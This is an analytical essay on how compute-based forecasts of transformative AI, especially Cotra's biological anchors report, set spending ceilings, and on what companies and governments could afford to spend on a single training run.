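# How the assumed funder changes spending ceilings in compute-based AI timeline forecasts

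## How compute-based forecasts turn money into a date

Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI compare the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that somebody could pay for. Transformative AI means AI whose economic effect is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The affordable amount grows each year as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger, and the forecast date is the year it overtakes the amount required. Budgets cannot outgrow the economy for ever, so these forecasts also need a spending ceiling, the most that a funder is able and willing to spend on one attempt. How high that ceiling should be depends on who the funder is.

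Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this type, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra takes "transformative" to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration of growth, which would raise the world economy's growth rate from about 3% a year to about 30%. The forecast covers only one route to that outcome. *Grokking bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes this route as training a single very large model, many copies of which would together have the transformative effect.

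Training is a form of trial and error. The model's output is compared with the right answer or given a score, its internal settings are adjusted slightly, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind that produces a model, and the "largest" run is the most expensive one at a given date. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost around $1 million, and Cotra treats it as the most computation-heavy run of 2019. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that each take days or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, well beyond the total wealth of the world.

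Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model needs, so Cotra estimates it using six "biological anchors", all of which assume the algorithms of 2020. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32 and, after upward adjustments, has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP (weighted 5%). The highest counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP (weighted 10%). Three anchors in between assume a neural network that runs on somewhat more computation than the brain, and they differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network was an improvement: seconds to minutes (median 10³¹, weighted 20%), minutes to days (3 × 10³⁴, 30%), or up to many years (10³⁸, 15%). The sixth assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (3 × 10³³, 10%). The remaining 10% goes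 to the possibility that all six are too low. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Cotra put most of the work into it and relatively little into prices, algorithms and willingness to spend.

### The affordability condition

A transformative training run becomes affordable in the first year in which

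spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ required FLOP.

Spending is what the funder pays for computation in the largest training run, and the spending path is its forecast from year to year. Algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the computation needed for a given result since some base year. The product on the left is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain. For example, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson, estimates that reaching a given level of capability in 2024 took about a tenth of the computation needed in 2022. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 therefore counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2022 terms.

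Each of the three factors grows roughly exponentially. If spending doubles every *a* years, FLOP per dollar every *b* years and algorithmic gain every *c* years, then after *t* years effective compute has grown by

2^(t/a) × 2^(t/b) × 2^(t/c) = 2^(t × (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)).

Growth rates therefore add once they are in doublings per year, and the waiting time follows directly:

years = log₂(required FLOP ÷ effective compute at the start) ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

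Along with the report, Cotra published a template spreadsheet where readers can enter their own values. It comes with these defaults, in 2020 dollars. "Frontier GDP" is the GDP of the largest national economy.

| Input | Default value | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | |
| Growth of spending | doubles every 2 years | 0.50 |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of frontier GDP | |
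| Growth of frontier GDP | 3% a year | 0.04 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years | 0.40 |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ | |
| Required computation | halves every 2 years | 0.50 |

Before spending reaches the ceiling, the three trends add up to 1.4 doublings a year, so effective compute grows about 2.6-fold annually. The binding date is the year when spending reaches the ceiling. After that, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, so it contributes 0.04 doublings a year instead of 0.50.

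Under the template's defaults, the largest run in 2025 costs $1 billion and, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, performs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The template counts algorithmic gains from that year. Suppose the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP, the median of the anchor with the shortest learning episodes. The shortfall is then a factor of 25,000, or 14.6 doublings. Closing it takes 10.4 years at 1.4 doublings a year, which gives a date in 2035. By then spending has risen 37-fold to $37 billion, still well under 1% of American GDP, while FLOP per dollar has risen 18-fold and algorithms have improved 37-fold. The run itself would perform only about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with better algorithms making up the rest of the requirement.

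Every extra factor of ten in the compute requirement adds 3.3 doublings, or about 2.4 years while all three trends hold. The medians of the lowest and highest anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, so uncertainty about biology can shift the forecast by about 31 years at that pace, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling.

By default, the template halves required computation every two years for every anchor. In the report, the halving time ranges from 2 to 3.5 years, because Cotra expected less room for improvement where an anchor already implies a low requirement. The template also doubles spending every two years by default. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, but the passages it quotes from the report give two years.

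The compute requirement is a probability distribution, so the probability for each year is the share of the distribution at or below that year's effective compute. Hadshar reports that Cotra's own best guesses, including the anchor weights above (the template weights all six equally), give about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The computed median is 2052, and Epoch AI notes that Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restates the 2020 result as a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. By 2022, Cotra's own median had moved to 2040.

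These dates mark when somebody could afford the computation, not when the system will exist, let alone when it will have changed the economy. Karnofsky points out that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter, any of which could prove harder than paying for chips. The system could also arrive earlier than forecast if someone finds a cheaper route than one giant training run. For roughly these reasons, Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the distant future.

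### How much of the growth is money

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Their median answers implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, computation prices would halve every 4.1 years, and required computation would halve every 1.6 years. Together, these rates mean that affordable computation gains on required computation by about one doubling a year (0.12 + 0.24 + 0.63), instead of 1.4. Spending also started lower, since they expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. The median date moved to about 2090, and slower spending growth contributed more to the delay than any other input. The tournament is weak evidence about spending, as the $35 million figure was already wrong in 2023, but the result shows how much the date depends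 on the spending path.

Effective compute has grown much faster than either set of inputs implies. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Epoch AI's figures to put this growth at 10.7-fold a year, and concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. A halving time of 2 to 3.5 years means an improvement of 22–41% a year, whereas the retrospective's figure is 200%. That is 1.6 doublings a year from algorithms alone, more than all three default trends combined.

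Spending accounts for a little over a third of the growth in both forecasts, so money matters about as much now as it did in the 2020 template. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, companies multiply their spending by about 2.5 each year, which contributes 1.3 doublings out of a total of about 3.6. In the 2020 template, spending contributes 0.5 out of 1.4. A funder that stopped raising its budget would slow growth by about the same proportion in either forecast, though the newer one has fewer years left to delay.

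The sum may understate the importance of money, because it treats the three trends as independent. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the advantage also grows with scale in the largest runs, a funder that cannot scale up loses part of the algorithmic gain too. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, their results are extrapolated to runs five orders of magnitude larger, and Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the improvement. Its own best guess is that software as a whole improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

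### What a spending figure counts

In the affordability condition, spending means the price of the computation in one training run. Company accounts and government budgets rarely list that price, and the figures they do list can differ from it by a factor of ten or more for reasons unrelated to the funder's wealth.

Spending as a percentage of GDP can be confusing because GDP is a yearly flow, while big projects last for several years. Suppose a project costs $100 billion over five years in an economy of $20 trillion. Its total cost is 0.5% of one year's GDP, but its average annual cost is 0.1%, and either percentage could be quoted correctly. Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and the passages that Hadshar quotes give their costs as totals over several years. Training runs are shorter. The tournament's forecasters mostly thought it unwise to let one go on for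 more than a few months, so its whole cost could fall in a single year's budget.

Buying hardware also costs more than using it for a single run. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $40 billion and lasts four years. A run that occupies it for three months uses up one-sixteenth of its life, or $2.5 billion, leaving aside electricity and staff. Cotra's prices cover only this use. They started from the rental rate of a chip, about $1 an hour, and Cotra later added that big companies pay two to three times less. Capital expenditure, by contrast, is what a company pays in a year to acquire long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The difference matters near the spending ceiling because, at the ratio in this example, a run priced at 1% of GDP would occupy hardware worth 16% of GDP. A longer run would need less hardware for the same computation. Someone still has to pay for the whole cluster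 upfront, although a funder that can rent out the chips afterwards, or sell what they produce, recovers some of the outlay.

A project must also pay for salaries, data, and the smaller experiments that show researchers what to train, so only part of its budget goes to the final run. Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation in the final run, which makes the final run's share between 10% and 50%. With a share of 20%, a funder that has raised $50 billion can afford a $10 billion run. The share may be lower in a company with many other uses for its computers. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* compares Epoch AI's estimate of about $400 million for training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, with the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. The training estimate is under 6% of that total, but the total covers all of the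 company's computing, not just the development of one model.

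## How the 2020 report set its spending ceiling

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long training runs could keep growing before the funder could no longer pay for the next one, first for the US government and then for a large technology company. Cotra's 2020 forecast has one spending path and one ceiling, but it draws on both kinds of funder, using company finances to set how fast spending grows and government projects to set the ceiling.

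### Carey's limits for a government and a company

Carey started from an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, which means growing tenfold about every 0.97 years. It had grown 300,000-fold in six years, from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The price of computation was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

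Carey estimated from two figures that AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million. The hardware had cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind, which built the program, also used that hardware for other projects. The final training run would also have cost $35 million at public rental rates, but Carey thought that Google, DeepMind's owner, paid about a tenth of those rates. That puts the final run at about $3 million, or $3–10 million including the experiments that led up to it.

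For the government's limit, Carey took 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme of Moon landings. For the company's limit, Carey took $20 billion, close to what Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion) each spent on research and development in a year. The time until costs reach a limit is then

years = log₁₀(limit ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise in cost.

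The government's limit is 20,000 times the starting cost, or 4.3 factors of ten, which would take 4.9 to 6.0 years to reach. The company's limit is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 factors of ten, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. Carey gives these as 5–6 years and 3.5–4.5 years. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, either funder could continue for about 3.4 to 4.2 more years, for a maximum of about ten years in total.

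The formula in Carey's footnotes uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in computation per year, but 0.97 is the number of years per tenfold increase. With that corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the trend lasts 4.5 to 5.5 years on government money and 3.5 to 4.2 years on a company's. The error has little effect because 0.97 is close to 1.

Ten times as much money therefore extends the trend by little more than a year, because costs were rising so fast. The choice of funder matters more when spending grows more slowly. If spending doubles every two years, as in Cotra's template, it takes 6.6 years to grow tenfold, so a ceiling ten times as high delays the date when spending reaches it by at least that long.

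Spending never came near either of Carey's limits. In 2018 Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would continue for another five years. Carey called this a bold prediction, since private organisations would already have dropped out by then. The trend broke much sooner, and for other reasons. One team in the forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed pointed out that the largest run of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. Epoch AI mentions evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. The early break is consistent with Carey's analysis, which presented the limits as upper bounds and allowed that the trend might stop earlier if AI research yielded less than people hoped. But because the trend broke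 for other reasons, the episode is very weak evidence of what either funder would have been prepared to spend.

### A company's money up to 2040

Carey's starting cost included preliminary experiments, so it was right to compare it with a limit on the whole experiment. Cotra's forecast counts only the final run, so a funder's total budget cannot be used directly as the ceiling. Cotra derives the ceiling in the fourth part of the report, subtitled *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*, and Hadshar quotes most of the derivation.

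Cotra's spending forecast begins with a rapid rise to $1 billion in 2025. That is 1,000 times AlphaStar's cost of about $1 million, or ten doublings in about five years. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace of spending and with what companies like Google could afford. Cotra also thought there was enough excitement about the field for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run that only had to produce promising research. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished runs already cost $2–8 million, and thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. In 2022, after a fall in the stock market that hit technology companies especially hard, Cotra considered a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely.

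For the years after 2025, Cotra bases the argument on a much larger potential payoff, a transformative model. She supposes that a company has already spent $1 billion on a training run and sees a chance to train such a model, then estimates how much more it could spend over the next couple of decades.

The first source is cash. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Cotra observed that only a few people at the top of each company would have to agree to spend it. The second source is debt. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for such a project. Borrowing much more than its market value seemed unlikely, particularly for a single risky venture.

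Cotra then divides the total by 2 to 10 to get the cost of the final run. Combining the ranges gives the following totals.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in hand | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Borrowing | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Whole project | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Project cost as a multiple of the final run | 10 | 2 |
| Final run | $15 billion | $300 billion |

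Cotra concludes that a company could spend "hundreds of billions" on such a project by about 2040, of which about $100 billion would pay for the final run. That is somewhat above $67 billion, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The higher figure is easy to defend because Cotra expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving, which would let them borrow and raise more than they could in 2019. But the result depends on the final run taking a fairly large share of the budget. If the whole project costs ten times as much as the final run, a $100 billion run implies a $1 trillion project, well beyond what the table allows.

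These estimates concern what a company could spend. A project near the top of the range would use up its cash and leave it with debts of half its market value, and the only reason given for expecting its leaders to accept this is the size of the potential payoff. The tournament's forecasters mostly reasoned differently, and many applied a modest multiplier to current costs without asking how much a rich company could raise. Their median path reaches only about $300 million in 2050, which is below any plausible ceiling. The estimated cost of training GPT-4.5 already exceeds that. Estimating spending from a company's resources has therefore been more accurate so far than extrapolating from current costs, although one case is limited evidence.

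The path from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is a hundredfold increase, or 6.64 doublings in 15 years. The doubling time is therefore 2.26 years, which Cotra rounds to "about two years". The template uses 2 years. Hadshar lists 2.5 years, which comes from Cotra's model. Cotra reviewed the comparison and agreed that this figure could stand for the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Starting from $1 billion, the company's budget in 2040 is $181 billion with a doubling time of 2 years and $64 billion with 2.5 years, a nearly threefold difference between two roundings of the same estimate.

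*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was "pretty close" on willingness to spend and more or less predicted the boom in data centres, which seems a little generous. The retrospective describes spending on chips and data centres, which is capital expenditure, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run. The growth rates also differ by more than "pretty close" suggests. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, spending doubles about every nine months and goes from $1 billion to $100 billion in five years, instead of the fifteen in Cotra's forecast. If growth continues at anything like that rate, spending will reach the limit of what a company can afford around 2030, and the question of who could pay for more will arise a decade earlier than Cotra expected.

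### One percent of a country's GDP

Cotra expected that, in the long run, spending on computation would grow with the GDP of the largest national economy, and assumed growth of 3% a year because the United States had averaged about that over the last few decades. Cotra assumed that the computation for a single run would cost at most about 1% of GDP, using as reference points the Manhattan Project, at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, at about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses the same threshold, which it calculates as $233 billion from US GDP in 2021.

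At 3% growth a year, $233 billion becomes about $410 billion by 2040. That ceiling is about four times the $100 billion that the company in the previous step can spend on a final run that year, which is the budget that produced the growth rate. Spending keeps growing at the company's rate until it reaches the country's limit. If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the limit around 2042 or 2043, at about $440 billion. With the unrounded doubling time of 2.26 years, it reaches the limit in 2045, and with 2.5 years, in 2047. These dates assume constant growth up to the ceiling. Cotra's model uses a logistic curve, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 analysis written for Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, so growth slows as spending approaches the limit and the last stretch takes longer.

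The funder, or at least the evidence about the funder, changes somewhere on that stretch, but none of the model's spending inputs identifies who pays. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the payer as "governments and/or organizations", which is a fair reading of the model but doesn't resolve the difficulty. A reader who thinks only companies will fund these runs has no reason to accept the 1% ceiling. If the reader instead expects a government to step in, there is no reason to assume it would wait until a company had reached its limit.

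The single path could still hold if companies kept growing until they could reach the ceiling themselves. Under Cotra's rules, a company that has cash worth 10% of its market value and can borrow another 50% can raise 60% of its market value for one project. A final run of $440 billion means a project of at least $880 billion, which requires a market value of about $1.5 trillion. If the project costs ten times as much as the final run, the market value has to exceed $7 trillion. Companies could conceivably grow that large by the 2040s, but applying the ceiling to them would need a separate argument, because Cotra's argument for the 1% is about government programmes.

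Even for a government, the 1% ceiling fits poorly with the two precedents, because Cotra applies it to the final run alone, while the figures for Manhattan and Apollo (1.7% and 3.6% of a year's GDP) cover whole projects. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, a final run at 1% of GDP implies a project at 2–10%. The bottom of that range lies between the two precedents, but the top is nearly three times Apollo. Dividing the precedents by the same 2 to 10 gives a final run of 0.17–0.85% of GDP based on Manhattan and 0.36–1.8% based on Apollo. A 1% ceiling is therefore possible only on the Apollo figure, and only if the final run takes at least 28% of the project's budget. If it takes 22%, the middle of Cotra's range on a logarithmic scale, the precedents give ceilings of about 0.4% and 0.8%.

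*Transformative AI and Compute* attributes the higher figure to the greater economic and strategic value of AI. A government that expected the project to produce a transformative system might well pay more for it than it paid for a Moon landing. This is a plausible reason to set the ceiling above the precedents, but it doesn't establish how far above, since it would equally justify a ceiling of 2% or 3%.

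People have also meant different things by the 1%. *Transformative AI and Compute* averages the precedents to around 0.5% of GDP a year for four years, and describes Cotra's limit as up to 1% a year for up to five years, which could total 5% of one year's GDP, or over $1 trillion in 2021. The sentence Hadshar quotes sets the maximum for a single training run at about 1% of the largest country's GDP, without mentioning a period of years. Carey calls 1% the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, but the source quoted in support gives the project's cost over three years as nearly 1% of GDP in 1945. The wording alone therefore leaves the ceiling uncertain by up to a factor of five.

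The assumed 3% growth is also open to question. One forecast in the tournament allowed for an AI-driven economic explosion, which would let a funder put almost any amount into the largest project. Carey had similarly said that the 2018 trend could last much beyond a decade only if output grew at least tenfold every year. Cotra's choice is defensible as a default because the forecast date comes before the transformative system exists, so that system cannot yet have raised growth. But less capable systems might raise growth earlier, and a fixed 3% leaves that out.

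### A nation's product or the world's

Cotra released the report as a draft in 2020, in the forum post *Draft report on AI timelines*. The post describes the report's quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" and says that most of the work until then had gone into the structure of the framework. One commenter argued that a spending ceiling based on gross world product (GWP), the combined GDP of all countries, would make more sense, because multinational corporations might well do the spending and their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on that of any one country. The commenter said this would add at most two or three doublings of spending, which would take four to six years at a doubling time of two years.

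Cotra considered setting the ceiling as a fraction of GWP instead of GDP, but wanted to use a lower fraction for GWP because coordination would probably be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. Cotra chose GDP because more past projects had a known cost as a share of it.

The two adjustments largely cancel out. If world product is about four times the GDP of the largest country, 0.25% of world product equals 1% of that country's GDP. Changing the base makes a difference only if the fraction falls by less than a factor of four, and neither side of the exchange had evidence on that. The commenter pointed out that a company like Alphabet has no army or welfare system to pay for, and so might devote a much larger fraction of its resources to AI than a state could. It also has far fewer resources. The commenter guessed, without quantifying either effect, that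 the two would roughly offset each other and leave about 1% of total GDP for very large projects.

Cotra added in her reply that the nation-sized thing need not be "a literal nation". On this view, the 1% is an estimate of how much a group as rich as a large country can coordinate to spend, whatever its legal form, so the change from a company to a country is less of a contradiction than it looks. But the precedents become weaker evidence, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo were state projects that did not have to make a profit. A company of the same size would have to expect a return, or find lenders who did.

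Cotra acknowledged this and sketched a way to estimate a company's limit from its incentives, though the 1% ceiling was not calculated this way. The estimate would start with the value a transformative model creates for the world, take the share the firm could capture as profit, and combine this with a projection of the leading firm's size to infer how much a rational firm should invest.

The commenter doubted that rational investment was the right guide, since a company might pay for transformative AI from a budget for exploration or altruism, which need not earn a return on schedule. The commenter cited Microsoft, part of whose profits went to global development because one of its owners gave them away. Cotra agreed that spending could differ from the rational amount but thought it more likely to fall short, because the potential profits might be unprecedented while companies could raise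 only limited capital. If that is right, a company's ceiling depends on how much its lenders and investors will risk, as in Cotra's estimate for 2040, and there is no particular reason to expect it to equal 1% of any country's GDP.

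## What a single company can spend

One percent of US GDP is now more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026). No company has spent anything like that on one training run, but the largest technology companies now spend more than half as much every year on chips, data centres and other equipment. We can estimate a company's ceiling either by adding up the money it could raise or by working out what a successful run would be worth to it and assuming that it would pay no more than that.

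### Cash, cash flow and debt

Five companies together plan as much as $828 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The table compares these plans with operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it buys equipment, and free cash flow, which is what remains afterwards. The ranges for Alphabet and Meta come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon's cash flow comes from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026), and Microsoft's free cash flow comes from a Chinese market report, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026).

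| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Recent cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Operating $168 billion, free −$42 billion (year to September) |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Free −$9 billion (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Operating $183 billion (latest financial year), free $19 billion (third quarter) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Free cash flow negative (third quarter) |
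| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Free cash flow negative (third quarter) |

Cotra's estimate of what a company could spend counted cash on hand and borrowing, but operating cash flow is now a larger source of funds than the cash either Microsoft or Amazon held in 2019. Microsoft could cover $310 billion with 20 months of operating cash flow, and Amazon could with 22 months.

Nearly all of this money already has a use, however. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and the $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots and satellites. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. A company that put its whole cash flow into one training run would have to stop building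 data centres for its paying customers.

Lenders would have to supply the rest, and they have recently been generous. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and data-centre developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for construction. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, backs $30 billion of the chip debt. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unbacked $4.5 billion, which also ranks last for repayment, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading AI developers.

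I would expect lenders to treat one enormous run quite differently.

Chips and buildings are good collateral because a lender can repossess them and lease them to someone else. A training run uses up part of the hardware's life and leaves only a model, which may be worth very little if the run fails. The loans to Anthropic are therefore strong evidence about who can finance a cluster, but much weaker evidence about who can finance a run. Alphabet's obligations have the same limitation. Fitzgerald notes that at the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. The total is more than three times the ceiling, but it covers several years and includes energy and stock as well as computers.

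Shareholders are already nervous about AI spending. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Amazon (2026) had just reported its highest operating margin ever, yet its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors worried about how much cash it was using. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 13%, according to 罗, after it forecast lower capital expenditure in its 2029 financial year and limited further fundraising before 2030 to $20 billion. Shareholders have not stopped the spending, however. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan" and expects to spend more in 2027. But spending $310 billion on one run would worry shareholders much more.

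Only part of a project's budget pays for the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. OpenAI's share is just below Cotra's range of 10–50%, and the other two are in its lower half. Including salaries and data in the budget would reduce all three shares further.

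Cotra's method gives a wide range with current figures. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion, with $100 billion in cash and Microsoft's operating cash flow, puts two years of that cash flow into the project and borrows 10–50% of its market value, the range Cotra thought possible.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in hand | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Two years of operating cash flow | $366 billion | $366 billion |
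| Borrowing | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Whole project | $766 billion | $1,966 billion |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Final run | $74 billion | $444 billion |
| Final run as a share of US GDP | 0.24% | 1.4% |

The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about $180 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. The high case passes 1%, but only with heavy borrowing. Even with MiniMax's final-run share, a $310 billion run implies a $1.4 trillion project and more than $900 billion of debt. At 5.75%, interest alone would take more than a quarter of the company's operating cash flow. The calculation also assumes the company stops all other capital expenditure for two years. If it kept investing as Microsoft did in the third quarter, its cash flow would contribute about $150 billion instead of $366 billion.

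### What a successful run would be worth

A company might stop well short of what it could raise, because the run has to be worth the money. The most that a rational firm should pay for the whole project is

value created × share captured × probability of success ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years until the profit arrives.

Suppose the world economy is $110 trillion and an AI system raises its growth from 3% to 30% a year, in line with Cotra's definition of transformative AI. After a year, world output is about $30 trillion higher than it would have been without the system. Suppose also that the developer captures 5% of that gain as profit for one year before rivals catch up. If the project has a 25% chance of success, the profit arrives after three years, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the project is worth about $280 billion. With a final-run share of 9.6–22.6%, the firm should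 spend $27–63 billion on the final run, far below 1% of GDP.

The amount a developer can justify spending depends heavily on how long its lead lasts. By the second year the gain in output has grown to $69 trillion, so a developer that keeps its 5% share for one more year can justify a project of about $870 billion, three times as much. These inputs have little evidence behind them, and a company that wanted to justify a $310 billion run could easily find values that would support it. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what a company would have to believe to spend that much.

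In the discussion of Cotra's 2020 draft, one reader expected spending to go to one of two extremes, depending on the strength of AI companies' moats, or lasting advantages over competitors. If AI services were easy to monopolise, they would replace existing labour, their owners would reinvest the revenue, and a $1 billion training run would be plausible. If they became a commodity, competition would remove the profits and investment could stall very soon, perhaps after the first $100 million run that failed to pay for itself. Cotra thought the industry could end up anywhere between perfect competition and monopoly, and that an oligopoly, with a few large sellers, was most plausible.

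Spending has since gone well past $100 million a run, though developers' advantages over competitors don't look especially strong. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two to three years, with most businesses using several. Amazon would benefit from that outcome because it sells access to many developers' models. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost if most of the original spending went to exploration. MiniMax's high final-run share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's lower share does not fit, and three companies are too few to test the explanation conclusively.

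The leaders have nevertheless kept most of the revenue. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI also reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, about five times the rate five months earlier. So far this looks like Cotra's oligopoly, in which a lead is valuable even though rivals can follow. The lead has been enough to support training runs costing billions, but a run costing hundreds of billions would need a longer lead or a much larger profit.

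Strong moats can delay spending, because a company without close rivals can wait for costs to fall. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the retrospective on Cotra's forecast estimates, and chips become 30% more cost-effective, a $310 billion run costs only about $80 billion a year later. In the first version of the example, waiting a year reduces the project's value by about $25 billion but saves $230 billion on the final run, so a secure monopolist should wait. A company that expects a rival to take the prize in the meantime may not be able to. The case for spending is therefore strongest when competition is close but the winner's reward will last.

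### What the largest runs have cost

Cotra's template puts the cost of the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025 and, with spending doubling every two years, about $1.4 billion in 2026. Developers rarely publish the cost of their runs, so a comparison with actual spending has to start from their total spending on computation.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computing that year roughly evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models for users), which leaves about $8 billion for research and development. If final training runs took 9.6–22.6% of that, they cost $0.8–1.8 billion in total. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, roughly 80% of OpenAI's spending on final runs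 in 2024. If the largest run of 2025 took the same share, it cost $0.6–1.4 billion.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026. By the same steps, its largest run would cost $1.9–4.5 billion. Anthropic's spending provides a partial check. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60:40 split. Its spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. With the 2025 split and the same final-run shares, its largest run would cost $1.8–4.4 billion.

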